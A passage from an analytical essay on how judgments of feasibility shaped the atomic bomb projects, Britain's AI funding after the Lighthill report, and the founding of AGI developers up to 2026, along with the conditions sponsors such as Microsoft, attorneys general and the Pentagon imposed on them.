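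The British government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to examine whether an atomic bomb was feasible. The committee wrote that it had begun with more scepticism than belief (MAUD Committee, 1941), but it ended by recommending the bomb as a project of the highest priority, although nobody could test the main principle on a small scale. It thought the effort worthwhile even if the war ended before the bomb was ready, because no nation would want to be without such a weapon.

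| | Uranium-235 for one bomb | Cost | First bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | 1 kg | "Not prohibitive" | Several months to separate the uranium, at best |
| MAUD Committee, 1941 | 11 kg | £5 million for a plant that makes 1 kg a day | Material by the end of 1943 |
| What happened | About 70 kg | $1.2 billion for the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee | August 1945 |

The figures in the last row come from *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), which reports that Oak Ridge made about 165 kg between mid-August and the end of 1945, or 1.2 kg a day. That is close to the output of the plant the MAUD Committee had in mind. The committee's cost estimate, $20 million at the wartime exchange rate of about $4 to the pound, was too low by a factor of about 60.

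Until the summer of 1941, American scientists had mostly been thinking about uses of fission other than a bomb. In *Report of the Uranium Committee*, the physicist Arthur Compton's list of military uses began with scattering radioactive material over enemy territory, followed by powering submarines and other ships. In July, Vannevar Bush, who led American war research, received a draft of the British report on the bomb. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* calls the British report the most influential study of the bomb's feasibility, because it contained an actual plan by scientists whom Bush and President Roosevelt trusted.

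Bush had Compton's committee check the critical mass and destructive power of a fission bomb. On 6 November 1941 the committee told the National Academy of Sciences (1941) that fission explosives might become the predominant factor in military action within a few years. The Army formally established the Manhattan Project in August 1942. Once the project had its sites in Tennessee and New Mexico, officials estimated the total cost at about $400 million, but it came to $2 billion.

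Nearly every error in these estimates made the bomb look easier than it was. If the MAUD Committee had known the true cost, it might have told the government to wait until after the war. The British and Americans correctly concluded that a bomb would work and could be ready before the war ended, partly because they underestimated how much work it would take. Entrants in the break-even model also tend to overestimate their chances, but doing so does not always lead to failure.

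### Germany's decision

Within weeks of the outbreak of war, the German Army's ordnance office drafted several physicists to find out whether uranium could be used to make a weapon. The most eminent was Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate. Gottstein (2016), who worked under Heisenberg after the war, writes in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* that by 1941 Heisenberg had concluded that a bomb was possible in principle but would take many years. Heisenberg thought Germany could not build one during the war, and that its enemies probably couldn't either.

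In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, the German authorities ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time to be used in the war. The Army handed its uranium work to a civilian research council. In June 1942 Heisenberg and his colleagues met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and told him that Germany could not realistically produce a bomb in the time required. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* treats this meeting as confirming a decision that officials had already made. Heisenberg received the modest funds he requested to build a small reactor.

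Germany had money for a large gamble. Popp and colleagues put the whole wartime uranium programme at about 10 million marks, while the V-2 rocket cost 2 billion. They think the V-2 was about as heavy a burden for the German economy as the Manhattan Project was for the American one. Speer started the V-2 programme only after becoming convinced that trying to build a bomb was futile. The rocket improved on a technology that engineers already understood.

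Both sides therefore believed that a bomb was physically possible, but they disagreed over whether anyone could build one by a given date. That date depended on how long each side expected to fight. Reed (2025) singles out the months from autumn 1941 to mid-1942 in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of a recent history. In that period, the Germans lowered the bomb's priority because they thought it would be too difficult to make during the war, while the Allies sped up because they thought it could be decisive in a long one.

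### The dispute over Heisenberg

Historians disagree about why the German physicists did not get further. A 1956 bestseller by the journalist Robert Jungk presented Heisenberg as someone who could have built a bomb but secretly prevented it. The idea goes back to Farm Hall, the English country house where British intelligence held ten German scientists in 1945 and recorded their conversations. After the news of Hiroshima, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the others that they had failed because the physicists had not wanted to succeed. Walker recounts in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* that Otto Hahn immediately replied that he did not believe it. Erich Bagge, another of the ten, said it was absurd to claim this of all of them.

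Gottstein defends Heisenberg without accepting Jungk's story. He argues that Heisenberg sincerely judged the job too large and was relieved that nobody would order him to do it. He denies that moral scruples, sabotage or incompetence explain the outcome, and adds that Heisenberg had refrained from calculating a precise critical mass.

Walker concludes that whether the Germans tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means. The German state never made the industrial effort that a bomb needed, but in his view the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. He thinks much of their confusion at Farm Hall came from having almost no information about the American bomb, rather than from not understanding the physics.

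Popp and colleagues reject this. They say that the German bomb programme did not fail because it never started, and they offer several pieces of evidence:

- The scientists did no work on fast neutrons in uranium-235, the process on which the Birmingham calculation depended.
- By mid-1940 they had reason to think that a reactor would produce plutonium, another bomb material, which is easier to separate. The technical part of the Army's report of February 1942 contains no work on it.
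- About 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays appeared in German journals during the war, many by the people a bomb project would have needed.

Reed also disputes Walker's claim that nobody in Britain or America understood bomb physics thoroughly in the summer of 1942 either. By then British and American scientists had written reports on the critical mass, the yield and the danger of a premature explosion. (Reed is one of Popp's co-authors, so the two criticisms are not independent.)

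Popp and colleagues have the better evidence on whether the Germans had properly analyzed a bomb. They rely mainly on what the scientists wrote during the war, whereas the claims about motives come largely from men explaining themselves after Hiroshima. Yet they consider Heisenberg's conclusion about a uranium bomb entirely correct, even though nobody in Germany had done the work that would have justified it. Germany could not have built a uranium enrichment plant like Oak Ridge under Allied bombing. A few plutonium bombs were a remote possibility if an all-out project had begun by about mid-1940, when Germany had just defeated France and saw no need for them.

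At Farm Hall, Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. An expert who asks for that many people will get the blame if the project fails. If he says the technology would take too long to build, hardly anyone will find out he was wrong unless an enemy builds it. A sponsor may therefore never hear of a project it would have wanted to fund.

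Meanwhile, fear of a German bomb drove the Allied bomb project. Walker finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much without credible reports of the German work. Peierls read the German physics journals in the first years of the war and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. The Allies continued anyway, since the journals could have been a deception and nobody wanted to risk losing the war by trusting them. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the Allied project's original purpose, but work continued, and the first test took place two months later.

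### After the first bomb

The Soviet Union began with a small programme. The Department of Energy thinks that British discussions of the MAUD report probably gave Soviet intelligence its first warning of the Allied project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the British project and then at Los Alamos, passed technical details to Moscow. But Stalin did not order an all-out effort until August 1945, after Hiroshima, and Soviet scientists tested their first bomb four years later. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952.

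The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 removed the largest uncertainty for every government considering an atomic bomb, which was whether one could be built at all. An American official history published that same month described in general terms which methods had worked, so latecomers could avoid some of the dead ends. Building the plants was still enormously expensive.

But the bombs that proved the method worked also proved that the United States had it. Walker finds a comparable Soviet effort hard to imagine without the Manhattan Project and the attacks on Japan, but that leaves open whether Stalin acted mainly because he now knew that a bomb would work or because a rival had one. The British decision is a little easier to interpret, because British scientists had helped to build the American bomb and the government already knew that it could be done. By 1947, however, the United States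 had stopped sharing its nuclear technology, and ministers feared that Britain would lose its standing as a great power.

### The Lighthill report

A pessimistic judgment also reduced the number of people working on AI in Britain. The Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's university research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. His report, published in 1973, was scathing about attempts to build general-purpose intelligent machines. One of his main objections was the "combinatorial explosion". A program with ten options at each step must consider 10 billion sequences to plan ten steps ahead, and 100 billion billion to plan twenty. Lighthill argued that methods that looked impressive on toy problems would therefore fail on real ones.

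British funding for AI fell sharply after the Lighthill report, and research survived at only a few universities. The report was largely right about the methods of its day. The cuts affected only Britain, and American and Japanese researchers carried on. In 1983 the British government began funding AI again through the Alvey programme, worth about £350 million including industry's contribution. No British scientist had refuted Lighthill by then. The government acted mainly because Japan had announced its fifth-generation computer project, and less because of any new evidence about feasibility.

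This case also complicates the argument that sponsors should make their own assessments. Lighthill was independent of the researchers he judged, but a sponsor that relies on one outsider takes on that person's mistakes.

### Who set out to build AGI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, a term few academics would use at the time. Legg had publicly predicted human-level AI for around 2028. The founders thought that AGI was feasible and that hardly anyone was trying to build it, which is a strong reason to enter under the break-even rule.

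OpenAI began in December 2015 as a response to DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, later disclosed in a lawsuit, Sam Altman wrote that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did. He thought that, if so, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The founders' public announcement was vague about feasibility and said nobody knew when human-level AI would come within reach. Musk, one of the founders, left in 2018 and started xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI and Google.

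Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up their company in 2021. Several of them had found that language models improve predictably with more data and compute, so they had unusually good reasons to think that known methods would produce much more capable AI. They also believed that powerful AI was coming whatever they did, and that it was better for developers who cared about safety to be at the frontier. This is close to the saviour premium in Tan's model.

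In China, Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his own hedge fund. He told interviewers that he wanted to build AGI out of curiosity, and that Chinese companies should do original research instead of following American ones. Because he needed no outside investors at the start, he could act on his own belief that AGI was feasible without having to persuade them.

From 2024 on, more founders named superintelligence as their goal. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, and the company described superintelligence as "within reach" in its launch statement. By mid-2025 investors valued the company at $32 billion, according to Observer's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s A.I. Startup Hits $12B Valuation* (2025). Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was now in sight, as Meta spent heavily on a new team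 after disappointing results with its previous models. Microsoft formed its own team under Suleyman that November, after a new agreement with OpenAI allowed it to.

Yann LeCun left Meta at about the same time to found Advanced Machine Intelligence. His company works on "world models" instead of language models. World models learn how physical surroundings change and how actions will affect them.

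Other newcomers hope to reach superintelligence by automating research. Ricursive Intelligence (2025) raised $35 million to build AI that designs better chips, which would then train better AI. It presents this as a way to speed up progress toward superintelligence. In May 2026 Recursive Superintelligence announced that it had raised $650 million to build AI that improves itself. It had fewer than 30 employees and no product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026).

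The largest of these newcomers is Discovery Loop. Jeff Dean, until then Google's chief scientist, founded it in August 2026 with three colleagues from Google. CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* reports that on 2 December the company announced a $1.2 billion seed round, normally a start-up's first and smallest round of funding. The company wants to automate the whole cycle of proposing a hypothesis, running the experiment, judging the result and learning from it. It will start with machine-learning research and be its own first customer, according to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026).

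Dean claims that each of his 43 staff is at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knows, but he has published no data to support this. The company describes its purpose as "automating discovery to accelerate science and engineering", according to Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean*. It has not promised general superhuman AI, but a system that could automate discovery across most fields would be a large part of it, so the company is at least a borderline entrant.

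### Three motives for entering

The table sorts these developers by the motive that seems to have mattered most.

| Main motive | Developers |
|---|---|
| It can be done | DeepMind (2010), DeepSeek (2023), Safe Superintelligence (2024), Ricursive Intelligence (2025), Recursive Superintelligence (2026), Discovery Loop (2026) |
| A rival will do it | OpenAI (2015), Anthropic (2021), xAI (2023), Meta's team (2025), Microsoft's team (2025) |
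| The leading method will fail | Advanced Machine Intelligence (2025) |

Several of these cases could go in two rows. Anthropic's founders were both confident in the method and worried about who would use it. Sutskever has argued since late 2025 that scaling up present methods will not be enough without new ideas, which would move his company toward the last row. Thinking Machines Lab, founded in 2025 by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, fits no row well. Observer reports that it wants to build "collaborative general intelligence", so Murati may disagree with OpenAI mainly about what kind of AI to build.

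Founders may also hide a fear of being left behind, since they can raise money more easily by announcing that superintelligence is near. Altman's email is better evidence of motive than most because he did not write it for investors.

The second motive depends on the first, since nobody fears that a rival will do something impossible. But it requires much less confidence. In the earlier example with two states, fear of a rival could lead a state to try even if it saw as little as a 10% chance of success.

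Doubt about the leading method can also add entrants. The economic models mostly assume that superhuman AI is equally feasible for all developers, so bad news about feasibility reduces the number who try. LeCun's doubts, however, are about the method his rivals use. If he is right, the billions they spend on it won't produce superhuman AI, and someone else can still be first to build it. Someone who doubts that language models can lead to superhuman AI may therefore see more reason to found a company than someone who thinks that OpenAI has nearly built it.

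LeCun is also among the more than 200 individual investors in Discovery Loop, Infobae reports. So is Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who has warned for years that AI could escape human control. An investor list like this one is poor evidence that the investors agree about what will work or whether it would be good if it did.

### Governments

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Martin and Halina had already described such calls as common in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, written soon after the American military's research agency promised $2 billion for AI over five years. That sum is less than the combined first funding rounds of Thinking Machines Lab and Discovery Loop.

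Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, also want American leadership in AGI, but they prefer a broad effort across society, like the Apollo programme, to a narrowly focused one like the Manhattan Project. The US Department of Energy called on social media for a "new Manhattan Project" in AI, which Common Dreams criticised in *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the department to carry out the Genesis Mission, which is to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research. The order invokes the Manhattan Project, but the mission aims to use AI in science, not to build AGI.

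No government appears to have announced a state-run project to build AGI on a scale close to that of private spending, although a secret one is possible. The European Union announced a plan in February 2025 that included €20 billion for very large AI data centres. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI throughout the economy.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that the American government would eventually take over AI development. He expected investment in AI to grow a hundredfold and to produce systems that could do all cognitive work. He argued that the government would not leave such systems to a start-up, because they would decide military competition. Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, accepts his premises about investment, capability and military importance, but denies that a takeover must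 follow.

The atomic bomb supports Tabarrok here. In 1942 only governments would have bought a bomb, so nobody else would have paid to develop one. AI companies sell to the public and raise their own money, and a government can get much of what it wants by buying from them, as it does with aircraft and rockets. A state would have a stronger reason to take over if it wanted to keep the technology secret or stop companies from selling it. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Forethought tentatively guesses that merging the Western efforts would not be a good idea, because one project would concentrate too much power.

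Levin and Maas expected governments to rush to build general superhuman AI once money alone seemed enough to finish it, but the American government still has not done so. Officials may be less confident than the companies, or they may see no reason to pay for something investors are already funding. In the second case, the lack of a state project is weak evidence of what officials believe.

### How many entered

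Naudé and Dimitri predicted that the number of teams racing for AGI would probably never be very large. The developers named here number thirteen, counting Thinking Machines Lab. Three started between 2010 and 2021, and the other ten between 2023 and 2026. The list leaves out Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Zhipu that also say they are working toward AGI, and it includes several developers whose aims are narrower for now.

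Even as the price of staying at the frontier rose steeply, the number of entrants grew, perhaps because investors expected larger returns and better odds of success after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. But most newcomers are not paying that price. At Stargate's planned cost of up to $55 billion per gigawatt, all of Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion would buy about 22 megawatts of data centre, roughly a fortieth of xAI's Colossus 2. Only Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have gigawatt-scale computing power or firm plans for it.

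So the prediction has been fairly accurate for developers that can train the largest models, but very inaccurate for the field as a whole. One reason is that a newcomer can enter in stages. Suppose a new method has a 5% chance of working and would cost $50 billion to carry through. A developer that had to pay everything in advance would need a prize of $1 trillion to break even. If $1 billion is enough to find out whether the method works, the developer pays the other $49 billion only if it does. The expected cost drops to $3.45 billion, and a prize of $69 billion is enough to break even.

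Early investors may profit even if the method doesn't work. According to Mint, Discovery Loop was seeking money at a valuation of $50 billion weeks after it had sought $1 billion at a valuation of around $10 billion. The talks might not have led to a deal, and the company did not disclose the valuation for the round it closed in December. But an investor who buys at a $10 billion valuation and sells at $50 billion makes a large profit whether or not anyone builds the system, so their decision depends on what they expect the next investor to think.

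The newcomers are also not fully independent of one another. Eight of the thirteen have a founder who had already worked for, or helped to found, another company on the list, and a founder of DeepMind leads Microsoft's team. Successful developers train the people who leave to compete with them, and make some of them rich enough to do it, whereas in most models of entry the competitors come from outside. These founders' inside knowledge makes their decisions to enter more informative than an outsider's, but they saw much of the same evidence, so the eight decisions are not eight independent confirmations of feasibility.

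These companies also share backers. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and invested in Discovery Loop, and its venture fund helped lead the round for Recursive Superintelligence, as SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026) reports. The chip makers Nvidia and AMD backed both Recursive Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Nvidia and AMD profit from selling chips to AI developers whichever developer wins, so their investments are weak evidence of which method they expect to succeed.

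### Why famous cases prove little

These cases are famous partly because someone's judgment of feasibility seems to have decided them, so they are a poor sample for testing whether such judgments are usually decisive. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* observes that almost every week somebody calls for a new Manhattan Project, for cancer, solar power or global warming. People invoke the Manhattan Project because it worked. If uranium-235 had turned out to need a critical mass of several tonnes, the MAUD report would be little remembered, except as an example of wartime wishful thinking.

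A fair test would also need projects that went ahead although experts thought them hopeless, and promising ones, in the experts' view, that nobody funded. Grant agencies have records of both. They could compare proposals that reviewers rated equally valuable but not equally feasible, and see which ones were funded and what became of them. But most of these projects would be far smaller than an attempt at general superhuman AI.

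The list of AI developers has the same bias. Vicarious, a Californian company founded in the same year as DeepMind, also set out to build AI with human-level abilities and raised money from well-known technology investors. It moved into robotics, and Alphabet bought it in 2022. Histories of AGI rarely mention it, and other companies must have left even less trace. Leaving them out makes early believers in AGI look more perceptive than they were and the recent rise in the number of new developers look steeper than it was.

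Rejected projects rarely leave records as complete as Germany's. Historians can debate the German decision in detail because Germany lost the war and an American army unit collected about 400 secret reports from the country's laboratories.

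## Sponsors' conditions and what became of them

Most developers had to accept conditions from investors, parent companies or customers, though a few, such as DeepSeek, could start without outside money. Some of these conditions changed what developers did, but the most famous one never took effect. It tied Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's technology to the arrival of AGI, and the two companies removed it in April 2026.

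### Paying for something that is hard to assess

A summary from IEET, a technology think tank, compares Bostrom's first agency problem, between a sponsor and the people it employs, to paying someone to find you a house. You can't tell how many houses they looked at, and they won't have to live in the one they choose. The summary treats the sponsor's problem as an ordinary one, unlike the problem of controlling the AI.

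The problem is a common one, but the usual remedies work less well for general superhuman AI. A sponsor can't observe everything a developer does, so it can't write a contract that pays only for the work it wants. It may pay by milestone instead, which works well for a bridge because anyone can see whether the bridge has reached the other bank. But an AI developer can reach an agreed test score without getting much closer to the goal, and it has a reason to neglect any work that the milestone leaves out, such as safety testing.

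A board seat gives the sponsor a vote and some information, but a director who can't evaluate the research has to rely on the managers' account of it. Paying staff in shares gives them a reason to care about the company's value. That helps if the sponsor is worried about laziness or waste, but not if the sponsor wants more caution and the shares rise fastest when the company hurries.

### Payment in stages

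A sponsor can also pay in stages and stop if the early results are bad. In the earlier example of a newcomer with a new method, the first payment funded a test that showed for certain whether the method worked. Real tests are less reliable, because a project that will eventually fail can still produce an impressive demonstration.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and an attempt costs 20. A sponsor that has to pay everything at once needs a 20% chance of success. Now suppose it can pay 5 first, and the other 15 only if the project passes a test. A feasible project always passes, and an infeasible one passes a quarter of the time. If *p* is the chance that the project is feasible, the attempt is worth its cost when

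100*p* ≥ 5 + 15 × [*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*)]

This is true when *p* is at least 9.9%, so staging halves the entry threshold. A sponsor that estimates a 12% chance of success would refuse to pay all at once but agree to pay in stages.

All of the saving comes from infeasible projects that fail the test, so it shrinks if more of them pass:

| Chance that an infeasible project passes | Entry threshold |
|---|---|
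| 0% | 5.9% |
| 25% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 13.5% |
| 75% | 16.9% |
| 100% | 20% |

The developer wants to pass and usually knows more about the test than the sponsor does. A sponsor that sees a 10% chance of success and believes a quarter of infeasible projects pass expects a small gain. But if developers can choose their demonstrations so well that three quarters of infeasible projects pass, the sponsor will lose 6.6 on average. A developer can cause this without lying, just by showing the sponsor what its system does best.

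The need to raise more money can change a developer's work even when no contract requires it. In March 2019, OpenAI wrote that it could create the most value by focusing only on new technology, not commercial products (OpenAI 2019). In December 2024, it recalled that by 2020 it had to show its technology could earn revenue before AGI in order to raise more capital. It gave this account while arguing for a new corporate structure that would make it easier to raise money, so it had a reason to stress the pressure from investors. But it did change direction, and began selling access to its GPT-3 language model in June 2020, about 15 months after the first statement.

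### The AGI clause

In July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider. To cover its costs, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could choose whether to license any given technology, which meant that Microsoft was helping to pay for AGI without being promised a right to sell it.

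OpenAI described AGI in the announcement as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. That is closer to general superhuman AI than to most definitions of AGI. The company's Charter, published the year before, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

According to VentureBeat, by 2023 the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit were to decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover AGI. Microsoft's access to what might be the most valuable thing OpenAI ever made therefore depended on the judgment of OpenAI's board.

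The two companies also agreed on a financial test that year, according to documents that The Information described in December 2024. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029, The Decoder noted, so the test could have delayed an official declaration of AGI for many years. An unnamed source also claimed that Microsoft would get anything OpenAI developed by 2030, AGI or not. That claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public account, and outsiders couldn't check it because the contract was secret.

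By 2025 OpenAI's executives thought they would soon be able to declare AGI, according to a press report summarised by OODA Loop, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach it. Microsoft wanted the clause removed.

OpenAI and Microsoft compromised in October. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", but the panel's verdict would still decide when some of Microsoft's other rights ended.

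On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). On 27 April, they removed both. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026).

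| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | An expert panel, after OpenAI declares it | Nobody |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until AGI | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | Until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 if that is sooner | OpenAI is winding it down |
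| Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue | Until AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

The immediate reason for the last change was that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon and Microsoft thought this might breach their contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. This had little to do with AGI. Each side gave something up. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position said in The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026).

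Microsoft receives 20% of OpenAI's sales, up to a reported total of $38 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*. If both figures are right, the payments stop once OpenAI's cumulative sales reach $190 billion. The cap now serves part of the clause's former purpose by limiting what Microsoft receives if OpenAI becomes enormously successful, but it depends on a dollar amount that both companies can check.

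A related restriction probably did affect who tried to build AGI. A term in Microsoft's funding contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI on its own before 2030, until OpenAI lifted the ban in October 2025, according to The Decoder. Microsoft set up its superintelligence team the next month, and by June 2026 it had its own frontier models, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026). The ban had applied for years to one of the few companies that could afford a full attempt. Microsoft might have relied on OpenAI anyway, but its quick entry suggests that the ban mattered.

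### Why AGI made a poor milestone

OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and Microsoft from denying it for as long as possible. The Charter's definition could not have settled a dispute between them, because "most economically valuable work" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid, and it's unclear how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may need. A panel would have taken the decision away from the two companies, but its members would still have had to interpret the definition.

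The $100 billion test was more precise, but it measured profit rather than capability. A company might earn that much from a popular product that was far from AGI, while a system that outperformed people at most work might earn much less if several competitors had one too and prices collapsed. Because the test concerned profits that the systems *could* generate, applying it still required a forecast.

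Neither chief executive seemed to believe in the milestone. In 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", and Nadella dismissed companies' own claims to have reached it, as The Decoder pointed out.

The clause also gave Microsoft an odd incentive. Suppose a sponsor receives $10 billion a year until AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI is 5% a year, the sponsor can expect about 20 years of payments, worth $200 billion before discounting. If the chance is 20% a year, it can expect five years and $50 billion. Good news about feasibility therefore makes the right to these payments less valuable, whereas in the economic models it attracts money. AGI would presumably have made Microsoft's stake in OpenAI worth more, which would have offset this incentive, though a limit on investors' returns weakened that effect.

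Under the new terms, no panel will judge whether OpenAI has built AGI, and OpenAI has no formal duty to announce it, as Exame (2026) observed. The September dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI therefore had no bearing on the Microsoft contract, whereas under the October 2025 terms billions of dollars might have depended on the answer.

### Caps on investors' returns

Developers can also use their own legal structure to limit what sponsors may demand. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it created a "capped-profit" company controlled by its non-profit. The company limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. Any returns above the caps would go to the non-profit.

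Investors also had to sign an agreement that OpenAI's duty to its Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. OpenAI printed this in large purple boxes at the start of the paperwork. Only a minority of the non-profit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

A cap of 100 times the investment should deter very few investors. An investor who will receive either the maximum return or nothing breaks even with a 1% chance of success. A cap of 10 times the investment would raise that threshold to 10%. OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower caps as it made progress, which makes sense because they would be taking less risk.

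The caps lasted six years. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would replace them with ordinary shares. Altman said that caps had made sense when it seemed there might be one dominant attempt at AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This is plausible, because an investor who dislikes a cap can now invest in a rival that has none. If he is right, the growing number of entrants has made it harder for any one company to impose terms on its sponsors. But Altman also wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions, and that need alone is enough reason to offer investors more.

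The caps worked much like a windfall clause, since they would have sent most of an extremely large profit to a charity. In exchange for giving them up, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). Microsoft's 27% was worth $135 billion, so the Foundation held about 26%, and it will get more if the company reaches a certain valuation. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, a 26% share would be worth $2.6 trillion, whereas the old terms would have entitled the Foundation to everything above the caps. The Foundation is therefore richer than it would have been under the caps if OpenAI is moderately successful, but probably poorer if OpenAI builds something like general superhuman AI.

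### Who could enforce the non-profit's control

OpenAI had originally planned to end the non-profit's control as well. Later investors had reportedly made this a condition in two funding rounds, and could claw back tens of billions of dollars if OpenAI missed certain deadlines. The non-profit guarded the mission, which the first investors had agreed in writing to put before their money.

The non-profit kept control mainly because of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states. OpenAI's founding documents give it a charitable purpose, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), from legal experts, non-profit leaders and former OpenAI employees, urged the two attorneys general to block the change. It argued that building AGI was not OpenAI's mission, and that handing control of AGI to a for-profit company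 might violate the charitable purpose. In May, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said it had decided to leave the non-profit in control.

The attorneys general were sponsors in that they gave legal permission, and their conditions had more effect than the AGI clause did. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that agreements with them gave the non-profit Foundation a veto over new model releases. The Foundation also has the sole right to appoint the company's directors and shares the power to dismiss them, as Not For Private Gain explained after the restructuring. How much this restrains the company depends on who sits on the two boards. Directors of the Foundation also serve on the company's board, so a veto may require them to overrule a decision they took part in.

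Donors have found it harder to enforce their conditions. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the non-profit mission and that Microsoft had helped them. All the defendants denied wrongdoing. The trial opened on 27 April 2026, six months after OpenAI completed its restructuring and on the same day that OpenAI and Microsoft announced the end of the AGI clause. The attorneys general could object before OpenAI changed its structure, whereas a donor who sues may have to ask a court to undo a change that investors have already relied on.

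### Public benefit companies and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's for-profit arm is now a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, such a company must advance its stated mission and consider the interests of everyone it affects. Its directors can therefore turn down a profitable product without failing in their duty to shareholders. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance between profit and mission, so the public can't use this corporate form to hold a developer to its mission.

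Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it has gone further by letting investors put in billions of dollars without gaining control of the board. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people with no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the directors. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

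The trust is meant to address a different worry from OpenAI's caps. A cap limits how much investors gain from success, which should reduce their interest in reckless speed but also makes the company harder to fund. Investors in Anthropic keep their full share of the profits but give up influence. That seems easier to ask of them when money is plentiful. No public conflict appears to have tested whether the trustees would overrule investors on a decision worth billions, or whether the shareholders would let them.

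### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Sponsors sometimes want a developer to drop a restriction. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in later negotiations Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Dario Amodei refused the department's terms. In February 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and began removing Claude from its systems.

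Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, because the department had relied on two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, ruling that the department had punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

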